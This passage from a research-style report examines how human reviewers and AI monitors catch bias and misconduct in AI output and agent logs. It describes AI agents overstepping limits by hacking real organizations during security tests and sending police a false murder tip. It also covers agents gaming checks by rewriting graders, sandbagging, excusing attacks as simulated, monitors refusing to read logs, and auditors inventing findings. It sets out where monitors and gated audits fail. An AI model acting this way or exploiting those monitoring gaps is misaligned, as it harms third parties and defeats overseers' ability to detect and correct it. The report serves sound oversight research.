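Unlike racial minorities, women and sexual minorities gave higher ratings on all three topics, including the ones that did not concern their own group. People who often experienced discrimination also gave higher ratings, while familiarity with algorithms made no clear difference.

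Harm ratings depend on what people consider harmful as well as what they notice, so a higher rating does not prove that someone noticed more. Kingsley and colleagues read 108 explanations from people who had rated image search results as harmless. In 47, people reasoned that the search engine had done its job by returning relevant pictures. In another 31, people thought the pictures were diverse enough, often because they showed several races, even when every couple was heterosexual. Some of these raters had a stricter criterion for harm, in the signal detection sense, and others had checked only one kind of diversity.

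The experiment by Chen, Jang and Sundar gives more direct evidence about who notices bias. Its last part had equal numbers of Black and white participants. Black participants were more likely to identify the racial skew, mostly when the unhappy faces were Black. Political views matter in a similar way. Writers in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues noticed slant three times as often when it went against their own opinion.

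It seems natural to conclude that mixed panels catch more, but none of these experiments tested panels. The figures from Jakesch and colleagues allow a rough calculation. Suppose that each reader notices 10% of the texts that lean towards their own view and 30% of those that lean against it, and that two readers judge independently. The chance that at least one of them flags a slanted text is then:

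| Panel | Text leans left | Text leans right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two left-wing readers | 19% | 51% | 35% |
| Two right-wing readers | 51% | 19% | 35% |
| One of each | 37% | 37% | 37% |

The mixed panel catches hardly any more slanted texts overall than a like-minded panel, but it doesn't miss one side's slant far more often than the other's. This matters in training because a like-minded panel would steadily reward texts that lean its way. The benefit depends on letting a single reader flag a text. If both readers must flag it, the mixed panel catches only 3% of slanted texts, compared with an average of 5% for like-minded pairs.

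### Why a miss needs a stated standard

Readers can agree about what a text contains and still disagree about whether anything is wrong with it. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found that Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini all favored individualist values over collectivist ones, though Gemini did so less. Suppose a woman asks one of these models whether to take a job abroad when her parents want her to stay nearby, and it tells her to follow her ambitions. One reviewer might pass the answer as good advice, while another might flag it for ignoring her duty to her family.

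Whether the first reviewer missed something depends on which rule the model should follow. If it should help users pursue their stated goals, the answer is sound, because the user has said she wants the job. If it should present the main considerations on both sides, the answer is faulty. If it should treat users from different cultures alike, judging the answer requires a matched test, not just this transcript. When a developer reports a miss rate for bias without stating the rule, readers can't tell what the reviewers were supposed to find.

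Some disagreements that look like differences in values are partly about facts. Ten of the 108 people who rated image results as harmless told Kingsley and colleagues that the pictures reflected society. A developer could require pictures of doctors to match the real share of women in the profession, or to show women and men equally often. Those standards can conflict, but a page that shows only men fails both.

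Reviewers need a definition of "neutral" to judge whether a chatbot is biased. In an experiment by Fisher and colleagues, the neutral chatbot declined to take a position on 76% of the statements in a political questionnaire. Yet when people asked it about little-known policies that liberals tend to support, such as multifamily housing, both Democrats and Republicans moved in a liberal direction. A reviewer who expects a neutral answer to avoid taking sides would probably pass those conversations, but one who expects it to leave opinions unchanged would have to flag them, along with any plain explanation that made an unfamiliar policy sound sensible.

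## Agent logs: harmful actions found weeks or months later

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers gave reviewers a text to read. Companies that run agents produce far more text than their staff can read, so a harmful action can sit in a log for months before anyone opens the file. When the action is discovered, people may seem to have overlooked it even if nobody had read the log. Published accounts of several 2026 incidents are detailed enough to show which of the two happened, or at least which is more likely.

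### Break-ins during security tests

Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a piece of secret data (the flag). In four incidents, the model was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open. Each time, a model ended up attacking real organizations' computers.

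| Model | What it did | What it wrote about its targets | Found in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outside machine, collected passwords and read one person's data | Part of the exercise | August |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Broke into a company with almost the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise | July |
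| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Simulated | July |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated system after its own target had shut down | Simulated, until it recognized a real company | July |

Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In the Opus 4.7 run that the company studied most closely, the model worked on its intended target for about 1,800 actions before it found the real company. It then wrote that the website was real, and soon afterwards counted 433 users and called them real too. A reviewer could have seen that something was wrong without knowing anything about hacking, but only after getting past those first 1,800 or so actions.

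These logs almost certainly went unread. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk tests, a few of them live, but generally only ran automated checks on a sample of the transcripts afterwards. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the exercises knew about the open connection until late July.

### How Anthropic searched its logs

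Anthropic began searching 141,006 test runs on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. By the next day it had identified three of the four incidents, the earliest of them from April. The incidents had gone unnoticed for up to three months, until the company looked for them.

Anthropic did not find the January incident until August, when the log was about seven months old. It had left the July search to an AI agent because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose its findings quickly. Anthropic came across the transcripts the agent had missed while gathering material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Readers cannot tell from a figure like 141,006 which files a search left out, though the figure makes the search sound complete.

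Anthropic's later scan covered 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that the first stage flagged. The scan found the same four incidents.

Those four incidents involved seven runs, so the second stage had to pick out about one transcript in 1.3 million. If it had wrongly flagged only one harmless transcript in 10,000, people would have had 920 false alarms to check. The first stage also limited what the search could find. The bookkeeper's agent did its damage inside the firm's own accounting system, so its log might contain no outside address. A filter like this one would then discard the log before the second stage could examine it. People could have read only a tiny fraction of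 the 481 million transcripts, so for the rest, "found nothing" means that a program flagged nothing.

### Taking the model's word for it

People studied the transcripts from the July search and saw the attacks, but misjudged why the models had carried them out.

In its July report, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 had believed the public registry where it published its package was part of the simulation. The transcript seemed to support this. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the environment was staged, citing as proof that it did not recognize the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates and that the computers gave the year as 2026. The certificates and the date were genuine. When automated scanners installed the package, the model described them as scripted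 actors in the exercise.

Readers understandably accepted this account. The log of a hacking exercise is mostly commands and technical output, with some plain English passages in which the model explains what it is doing. Those passages are the easiest part to read, so someone following a run of 1,881 actions will probably rely on them to keep track. Mythos 5 referred to a simulation in its reasoning for 234 of those actions. The account also fitted the instructions, which stated that the model had no internet access.

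In September Anthropic withdrew this reading and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". By then it had compared the model's statements with the evidence in the log. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during the run, one at a time and without the earlier history. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labeled only 1% that way. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address whether the system was real for the other 27%.

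That comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The copies were answering a direct question, while the model in the run had a task to finish and commented on the question only in passing. It had also read that it had no internet access, and a person with the same instructions would also explain away some signs of a real network.

Another experiment gives stronger evidence that belief in a simulation didn't drive the attack. Anthropic took the log up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, edited it to make it clearer that the network was real, and had the model continue from there many times. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of reruns with or without the edit. If the belief had been driving the attack, weakening it should have made the attack less common.

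The belief did affect the model's behavior in one condition. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the computer was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do it. The model's statements were therefore poor predictors of its actions, but this does not show that it secretly knew the truth. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was aware of being dishonest, and Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what the results meant.

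Questioning the models did not settle the matter either, because their answers depended on how the investigators asked. The investigators paused the Mythos 5 run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might harm anyone. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of cases, and in 27% when the investigators described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. In 75% of its answers, Opus 4.7 said it had permission to attack the real company. When the investigators asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model conceded every time that it had no permission.

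In its July report, Anthropic also drew too hopeful a lesson from the internal research model, the newest of the models involved. That model had recognized that its target was a real company and stopped its attack, which Anthropic took as a reason for cautious optimism about more advanced models. When Anthropic later reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. Anthropic points out that a small chance of stopping at each point can still add up. If the chance were the same and independent for every further ten actions, the model would stop within 200 actions about 68% of the time. But if a model that continues once tends to keep continuing, it might never stop. A reader with only one transcript can't tell whether its outcome was typical.

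Mythos 5 behaved similarly in tests by AISI, the British government institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it, though AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

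In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulation. The model again often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat harmful behavior as important evidence even when a model has written that it is in a simulation. Models are sometimes right about this, so evaluators who follow the advice will count some harmless actions against them.

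AI monitors can make the same mistake as human reviewers. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, an AI model that reads transcripts and flags dangerous behavior, on the Mythos 5 log. The monitor would probably have missed the incident because it accepted the logged model's reasoning that the activity was permitted. It flagged far more of the actions when it could not see the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning would not work in every case, though. In the log of the internal research model, the harm was hard to recognize from the actions alone, and the monitor caught it only because that model had written about it.

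All of these conclusions about the four incidents come from Anthropic, whose models caused them. Anthropic has signed an agreement giving METR wide access to its transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks, but METR had apparently published no findings on the incidents by early December 2026. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the company's risks for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but they used only Anthropic's own report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which involved two METR employees, is about a different incident, the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

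### The false murder tip

A harmful action can also take only a moment. On July 18, 2026, an automated process at Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was a Philadelphia police appeal to the public for information about an unsolved murder. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model filled in the page's form. It claimed to "recall seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch.

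The model's tip went to the police department's spam folder and never reached the investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay unacceptable.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) adds that an internal review discovered the tip and also found that Claude models had exploited basic coding flaws on websites and bypassed fee requirements. Neither news report mentions anyone reading the log before September, so this was probably another unread log.

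If someone had read the log, they might still have passed it because the model seemed to have kept to the rules. Its instructions were never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out filling in forms. The reviewer would have seen the problem at once by asking whether the message was true, because a language model can't have seen anybody on a street in Philadelphia.

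The earlier searches did not find the tip either. The July search covered only cybersecurity tests. The larger search was for break-ins, which Anthropic considers significantly more severe than the tip and the related incidents. Anthropic's statement in September that it had found nothing else of similar severity can therefore be correct even if the log of the tip was among the 481 million transcripts.

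Anthropic has since switched off Claude's internet access in all its internal testing until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

### Warnings that people dismissed

In the incidents above, the harm mostly went unnoticed because nobody had looked, but Anthropic also describes a case in which people looked and misjudged what they saw. Some of the tasks used to train its models can reward cheating if they are badly designed, for instance if a model can get full marks without doing the work. Automated monitors flag suspicious tasks, and a person decides whether each flag is justified. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, and the flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

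Anthropic does not say how many flags reviewers wrongly dismissed, or why, but the conditions for review were poor. By spring 2026 the company was producing new training tasks faster than it could vet them, and flagged problems were accumulating faster than it could filter or fix them. In April it stopped changing its training tasks for about a month to check them. It flagged more than 10% of those in use, for problems ranging from technical faults to opportunities to cheat.

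With a backlog like that, the quickest way to deal with a flag is to call it a false alarm, and a reviewer who wrongly dismisses one may never find out. Reviewers may also have become stricter about accepting flags if many earlier ones had been wrong, but it is impossible to tell whether that was unreasonable without knowing how often the monitors raised false alarms. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make the flags more precise.

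Anthropic suspects that imperfections in its checks on training tasks contributed to the incidents it later found. Wrongly clearing a task has wider effects than passing one bad transcript, because the task affects every training run that uses it.

### What a pass rate hides

Many agent logs go unread because a program has already scored the run. If the agent retrieved the flag, it passed, and the evaluators report the share of runs that passed. That share can be too low or too high for reasons plainly visible in the transcripts.

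AISI analyzed the 6,390 transcripts from its hacking exercises, which covered nine models and 71 tasks with an average of ten attempts per model on each task, and found several reasons why scores were too low. One agent refused to do the task in 10% of its attempts. Another set off its provider's detector for policy violations in 30%. Several often gave up on difficult tasks, and in about 30% of their messages they said the task was impossible to solve with the information provided. Two agents used a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required one in every turn.

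A pass rate counts all of these as failures to hack. Suppose an agent can solve half of the tasks, but a detector stops 30% of its attempts, regardless of difficulty. Its pass rate will be 35%, and an evaluator who sees only that number will underestimate what the agent could do for someone who got around the detector. The transcripts show which attempts ended in a refusal, so the evaluator can report those separately.

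An agent that cheats by copying a published solution it finds online gets the same score as one that works out the answer. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models, searched its own transcripts for such cases. CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read them all, so it used AI models as reviewers.

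Three AI reviewers read each transcript with a rubric that listed the known ways of cheating on that benchmark. Each category came with examples of what did and did not count, and an extra category covered unforeseen cheating. The reviewers also received the score and information about the intended solution, such as the official fix for a software bug, because a reader who does not know the intended solution can mistake cheating for a quick success.

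For every suspected case, a reviewer had to cite the relevant messages, justify the suspicion and rate its confidence from 1 to 10. That lets a person check a flag without reading the whole transcript. In its main results, CAISI counted the cases where the average confidence was at least 5. Averaging reduces false alarms, but it can hide a case that only one reviewer noticed. If a reviewer who sees no cheating counts as zero, a case that one reviewer rates 10 and two others miss averages 3.3 and isn't counted.

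## AI assistance for reviewers

An AI model can do part of the reading when reviewers have too many transcripts to read or the faults are hard to spot. The simplest form of help is a critique, a written list of suspected faults. For each one, the model usually quotes a passage and explains what is wrong with it, and the reviewer confirms or rejects the comment.

A useful comment on the bookkeeper's transcript would be that the agent replaced a supplier's account number at step 19 and that the transcript contains no phone call. The reviewer can check this in a minute or two by reading step 19, rereading the request and searching for a call. Without the comment, they would have to keep the rule about phone calls in mind through all 31 steps.

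A critique therefore helps a reviewer look in the right place and recognize a fault, but the reviewer still has to decide whether the comment is right. How many faults the reviewer and the model catch together depends on three rates:

joint hit rate = h × a + (1 − h) × u

Here h is the share of faults that the critique lists, a is the share of correct comments that the reviewer accepts, and u is the share of unlisted faults that the reviewer finds alone. Suppose h is 80%, a is 90% and u is 50%. Together, the model and the reviewer catch 82% of the faults. If the reviewer trusts the list and hardly looks for anything else, so that u drops to 10%, they catch 74%, which is less than the 80% the model listed by itself. The reviewer may still be useful, because models also report faults that don't exist and somebody has to reject them.

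### Critiques of summaries and code

Much of the early work came from OpenAI. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues trained models to write critiques of summaries, and people who saw the critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed.

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues tried the idea on code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors planted a bug in a program and rated several critiques of the code. The researchers then trained a model called CriticGPT to write critiques that would score well. The planted bug gave the raters something definite to check for, and they agreed less about which critique was better when the code was unaltered.

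As described earlier, the contractors who reviewed code without help caught far fewer planted bugs than the models did. Other contractors compared the critiques without knowing who had written them. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time when the bug was planted, and 63% of the time when ChatGPT had made the error. The ChatGPT errors were all ones that a person had already caught, and these tend to be easier for people to spot.

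Some contractors started from CriticGPT's list of comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. They often deleted comments or kept them unchanged, but added new ones less often. Their critiques were more complete than those of people working alone. Compared with CriticGPT's own critiques, theirs were no more complete but contained fewer invented or trivial problems, so the contractors contributed mostly by removing bad comments.

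A model that lists more problems will include more real ones and more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues controlled this balance by having CriticGPT write many critiques of each program and choosing the one with the highest value of

score = r + λ × k

where r is a second model's estimate of how highly people would rate the critique, k is the number of passages it comments on, and λ is a weight that the researchers set. Suppose one critique has two comments and an r of 1.0, and another has five comments and an r of 0.4. With λ at 0.1, the short critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9. With λ at 0.3, the long one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. Raising λ works much like lowering a reviewer's criterion, since the critic flags more without becoming any better at telling real bugs from imaginary ones. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would help raters most.

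### Errors in "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. CriticGPT had been trained to check code, but most of these answers were not code. Whenever it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

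These two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had selected. If CriticGPT reported a problem in a quarter of all the answers rated flawless, then contractors lowered the ratings of 6% of those answers overall, the same share that second raters lowered without help. The result does show that the critic makes contractors' rereading more efficient, since each rereading was four times as likely to end in a lower rating.

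No one independently established which of these answers were faulty, so some contractors may have marked down a sound answer because the critique was persuasive. In the other 76% of cases, the contractor looked again and found no serious problem.

CriticGPT is now obsolete, and its task was easier than reading an agent's transcript. The programs it reviewed were short, and McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread over many lines, whereas the evidence in agent transcripts is often spread out.

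### When the assistant is wrong

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Google DeepMind, 2025) studied raters who used an AI assistant to check facts in AI output. The assistant made raters more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed them its verdict, its confidence and an explanation. Raters who saw only search results and evidence trusted it more appropriately.

Over-reliance is easy to overlook because it can coincide with high accuracy. In an invented example, raters check 100 claims, and the assistant is right about 90 of them.

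| Help the raters get | Right, of the 90 the assistant gets right | Right, of the 10 it gets wrong | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 7 | 75 |
| Evidence only | 78 | 6 | 84 |
| Verdict and explanation | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| Assistant alone, no raters | 90 | 0 | 90 |

Raters who see the assistant's verdicts score highest, but the assistant alone is just as accurate. These raters correct only two of its ten mistakes, while raters with no help judge seven of those ten claims correctly. If the raters' job is to catch the assistant's mistakes, the most important measure is how many they catch, and a company can measure this only by testing them on claims where it knows the assistant is wrong.

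When raters all follow one assistant, they repeat its errors, which can also do more damage than ordinary carelessness because the scattered errors of tired raters partly cancel out in training. McAleese and colleagues warn that AI critics may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones.

AI judges' verdicts can also affect the human labels that researchers treat as the truth. In the government testers' exercise that Seah and colleagues describe, the human annotators could consult the verdicts of two AI judges. The testers then measured how often the annotators and judges disagreed. If some annotators accepted a judge's mistake, it counted as agreement, and the judges looked more reliable than they were.

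### AI readers of agent logs

Companies now rely on AI monitors to pick out suspicious transcripts for people to check. To test how well monitors work, METR (2025) published MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. It covers two main kinds of misconduct, reward hacking and sandbagging. Reward hacking means getting a good score by cheating, for instance by handing in an untouched copy of a model the agent was supposed to train. Sandbagging means doing badly on purpose.

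The best monitors distinguished reward hacking from legitimate runs with an AUROC of 0.96, and sandbagging with an AUROC of 0.91. At a 5% false alarm rate, they caught 80% to 90% of the misconduct. Access to the agent's written reasoning made little difference for reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in the code, but a large difference for sandbagging, because a deliberate mistake can look exactly like an honest one.

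In October 2026, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same false alarm rate, the strongest model caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. In one transcript that every model flagged, OpenAI's o3 had rewritten the function that graded its work so that it would always pass. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the logs. A refusal leaves a transcript unread unless someone notices and sends it to another model.

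OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports a best hit rate of 98% for reward hacking and 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. At a 5% false alarm rate, that ratio would arise if about 3% of transcripts were faulty, and it gets much worse as faults get rarer.

Those 5,000 flags would come from about 62,000 transcripts. Annotators who studied failed agent runs took 35 minutes per transcript. At that pace, reviewing every transcript would take about 36,000 hours, and reviewing only the flagged ones would take 2,900. The monitor would cut the work by more than 90%, but five reviewers working 25 hours a week each would still need 23 weeks. If each flag pointed to the relevant passage and took five minutes to check, they could finish in a little over three weeks.

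Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not good enough where it is important to catch nearly every case, but very useful for estimating how common misconduct is. For such an estimate, individual false alarms matter less because a researcher can subtract the expected number:

share of faulty transcripts = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false alarm rate)

If a monitor with a 98% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate flags 8% of transcripts, about 3.2% of all transcripts contain misconduct. This estimate depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the false alarm rate is actually 6%, the estimate drops to 2.2%, and if the rate is 8%, there may be no misconduct at all. Researchers therefore need to measure the false alarm rate on transcripts like the ones they want to study, because a rate from another benchmark may mislead them.

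### How far the test results carry over

MALT probably overstates how well monitors would do in ordinary use. METR found its 103 natural examples of reward hacking partly by looking for unusual scores and searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack", so the collection was less likely to include cheating that the agent never put into words and that earned an unremarkable score. A monitor that reads text will naturally do well on examples found by searching the text.

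The sandbagging is artificial. METR looked for natural cases and found none, so it instructed a model to underperform and had another model delete references to those instructions from the first model's reasoning. METR acknowledges that these examples are often obvious, and that some kinds of sandbagging may leave no sign in a transcript.

MALT also contains 8,229 transcripts that METR presumed sound without reviewing them by hand. Based on the transcripts it did review, METR expects about 6% of these, or roughly 490, to be mislabeled. That is several times the number of natural examples it found. METR left the unreviewed transcripts out when it scored the monitors, but anyone who uses them as sound examples will count some correct flags as false alarms.

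Training monitors to find more faults can also teach them to report false or unsupported ones. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Rosu and Wang of Anthropic trained models to question other models and uncover hidden bad behavior. When the reward depended on how concerning an investigation looked, or on whether the auditor identified a planted behavior, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions they had not established. A judge that compared two investigations of the same model worked better, but the researchers also had to include models with nothing to hide, because false alarms rose without them. These auditors interview a model instead of reading a finished log, but a log reader rewarded only for finding faults would have the same incentive.

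### Saving money by reading less

Monitoring every action is expensive, so developers look for ways to monitor fewer. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) compared an AI auditor that ran throughout a transcript with "gated" versions that ran only when simple rules triggered them.

| Method | Unsafe transcripts caught | Safe transcripts flagged | Tokens per transcript |
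|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor without a gate | 81.5% | 11.8% | 47,800 |
| Gate with its first set of rules | 37.0% | 13.2% | 34,000 |
| Gate after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 14,600 |

With the first rules, the auditor missed almost two thirds of the unsafe transcripts. Many of these misses were probably search errors, since the auditor can't recognize a harmful action that the rules never show it. The researchers then had a language model tune the rules together with the auditor's instructions. The tuned version used less than a third of the tokens, and by the formulas given earlier, its sensitivity was about the same as the full auditor's (d' of 2.2 versus 2.1). It caught fewer unsafe transcripts than the full auditor because its criterion was stricter.

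### Very long transcripts

Like people, AI monitors do worse on long material. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, draws on six collections of transcripts. The four strongest AI judges were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two collections with long agent logs (one of them MALT) than on the other four. Length may not be the only reason, because the collections also differ in their tasks and kinds of cheating.

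Experiments that lengthen the same transcript are more convincing. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) cites Martin and Roger's finding that leading models miss subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens (about 600,000 words) of harmless activity come first. A monitor that misses 2% of such actions in a short transcript would then miss 4% to 60%.

*Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) found a different failure. The researchers lengthened transcripts of a simulated bank transfer task, and beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave sound transcripts higher suspicion scores than harmful ones. A reviewer who read the highest-scoring of these long transcripts first would have done worse at finding harmful ones than a reviewer who picked at random. The failed search-agent runs described earlier averaged more than 60,000 tokens.

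Long transcripts can cause more false alarms simply because they contain more actions to misjudge. The auditor in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* flags a transcript if it finds one action malicious or three suspicious. If an auditor with this rule wrongly calls 1% of harmless actions suspicious and never calls one malicious, it has under a 0.4% chance of flagging a harmless transcript of 31 actions, but a 58% chance of flagging one of 300. A developer who tunes a rule like this on short transcripts should expect it to flag most long ones, even when they are harmless.

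Models also differ greatly in how well they judge long transcripts. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), seven monitors judged agent transcripts of 2 to 64 turns. Two that were nearly perfect on short transcripts did barely better than guessing on long ones, and nothing in their short-transcript results predicted the drop. An average would hide this difference. If five monitors scored 99% and two scored 52%, the mean would be about 86%, even though no monitor scored close to that.

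In one condition of the same experiment, a single transcript contained no information about whether the agent had behaved badly. Monitors given only one transcript had to guess, and they were right about 50% of the time at every length. They could do better only when they also received a second transcript for comparison and a rule to apply, just as a reader needs both Daniel's and Laura's reference letters to see the bias.

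### The final report or the full log

A monitor that read only the agent's closing report would be cheaper, but Kezendirane's experiments show why that is risky. In them, an agent has to match orders with delivery records, and its visible score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. The agent can cheat by removing difficult orders from the list.

Suppose two agents are each given six orders. One works through all six, makes honest mistakes in three, and marks them all complete. The other does three correctly and deletes the rest. Both get a visible score of 100%, though each did only half the work correctly. The honest agent's report is wrong because it claims six correct results, while the cheating agent's report is literally true because everything left on its list is complete. A monitor that sees only the reports has little evidence of which agent cheated, and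 could easily flag the honest one.

Kezendirane gave monitors the logs of 60 runs by a small agent. The monitors saw either the full log alone or the log with a computed list of what each action had changed, such as which required orders had disappeared. The full log also shows these deletions. Fourteen of the runs contained cheating and 35 were honest failures. The table shows the results when the instructions named the two known ways of cheating.

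| Monitor | What it read | Cheating caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Log | 10 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Log and list of changes | 13 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Log | 10 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Log and list of changes | 6 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules, no AI | Actions and their effects | 14 | 1 |

The list of changes nearly gave away the answer, but neither model used it well. Llama, the weaker model, mainly became more likely to flag everything, whether or not it was cheating, and Gemini caught less cheating. With only 14 cases of cheating, the exact numbers are uncertain. The two fixed rules did best because Kezendirane had written them specifically for these two kinds of cheating.

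The monitors also differed on a third kind of cheating, which neither the rules nor the instructions mentioned. The agent raised its score by adding easy extra orders to the list and completing them. Gemini usually described this correctly but called it an unfinished task. It flagged none of 5 such runs, and none of 25 more in a repeat of the test, even under instructions that defined cheating as anything that raised the score without real progress. In Kundel's terms this is a decision error, because the monitor found the relevant action and dismissed it.

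With the full log, Llama flagged all 25 of the new runs and none of 25 similar honest ones, but its explanations described things that had not happened, such as the removal of required orders. A reviewer working from these critiques would look for the supposedly removed orders, find them still on the list and reject the flag, even though the agent had cheated.

*BenchShield* (2026) tested whether a model could identify reward hacking from the task, the full log and the result. The model missed 65% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the runs without cheating. The paper concludes that the log alone does not contain enough information. To know whether cheating worked, a reader may also need the grading program, which shows what the score depended on, and a record of how the run earned its score.

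Missing information can't be the whole explanation, because a model that was only guessing would be right about half the time, and this one was right only 36% of the time. Something in the logs seems to have misled it, and it may be that the legitimate runs looked odd while the cheating ones looked tidy.

### AI investigators

After an incident, reviewers have to work out what happened and why, not just whether a transcript is suspicious. METR (2026) had to do this when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The evidence included more than a thousand very long transcripts, so the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable". Hall and Thompson report that the analysis cost roughly $400,000 in computing fees.

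The investigators warned that their AI agents might have made errors that nobody caught. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake when they accepted Mythos 5's account of a simulated internet. A person who relies on an AI summary of such a transcript may therefore be reading the original agent's excuse, repeated by the AI that wrote the summary.

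*How good are slop-vestigators?* measured how much AI investigators find in the records of another incident, in which OpenAI agents had used an obscure German wiki as a message board. Twelve models investigated the records for up to two hours and wrote reports. The score combined their coverage of 38 findings from a human-written report on the incident with the quality of their summaries. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average of 51.5%, though in some runs it refused to continue partway through and a weaker model took over.

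A model may detect something but leave it out of its report, and a person who reads only the report won't learn about it, just as if the model had missed it. Reports were limited to 3,000 words, and when the researchers asked for 5,000, GPT-6 Astra's coverage rose by 6 percentage points. The model had evidently detected some things but left them out of the shorter reports as not important enough to include.

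OpenAI's models were also less likely than others to suggest that the agents came from an AI company. They were similarly unlikely to do so when the researchers changed the names in the records to Anthropic and Claude, which suggests that loyalty to OpenAI was not the reason. The researchers put the chance of a deliberate cover-up at about 5%. Whatever the reason, an investigator who used only OpenAI's models would have been more likely to miss the most important fact about the incident.

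### People and models compared

People with AI help could barely tell sabotaged research from sound research in a study led by the safety organization Redwood Research (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026, *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*). Their AUROC was 0.59, not significantly better than guessing. The best AI models working alone probably did better.

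Human reviewers can catch saboteurs that an automated audit misses. In a January 2026 experiment, Anthropic tested whether its usual checks would expose three models that it knew to be saboteurs. Its automated auditor exposed only one. A human auditor found the other two by reading some of the transcripts that had scored highest for concerning behavior. The scores had ranked the evidence highly but did not explain it. Three models are too few to estimate how often this would happen, and a person who reads only the highest-scoring transcripts will miss whatever the scoring ranks low.

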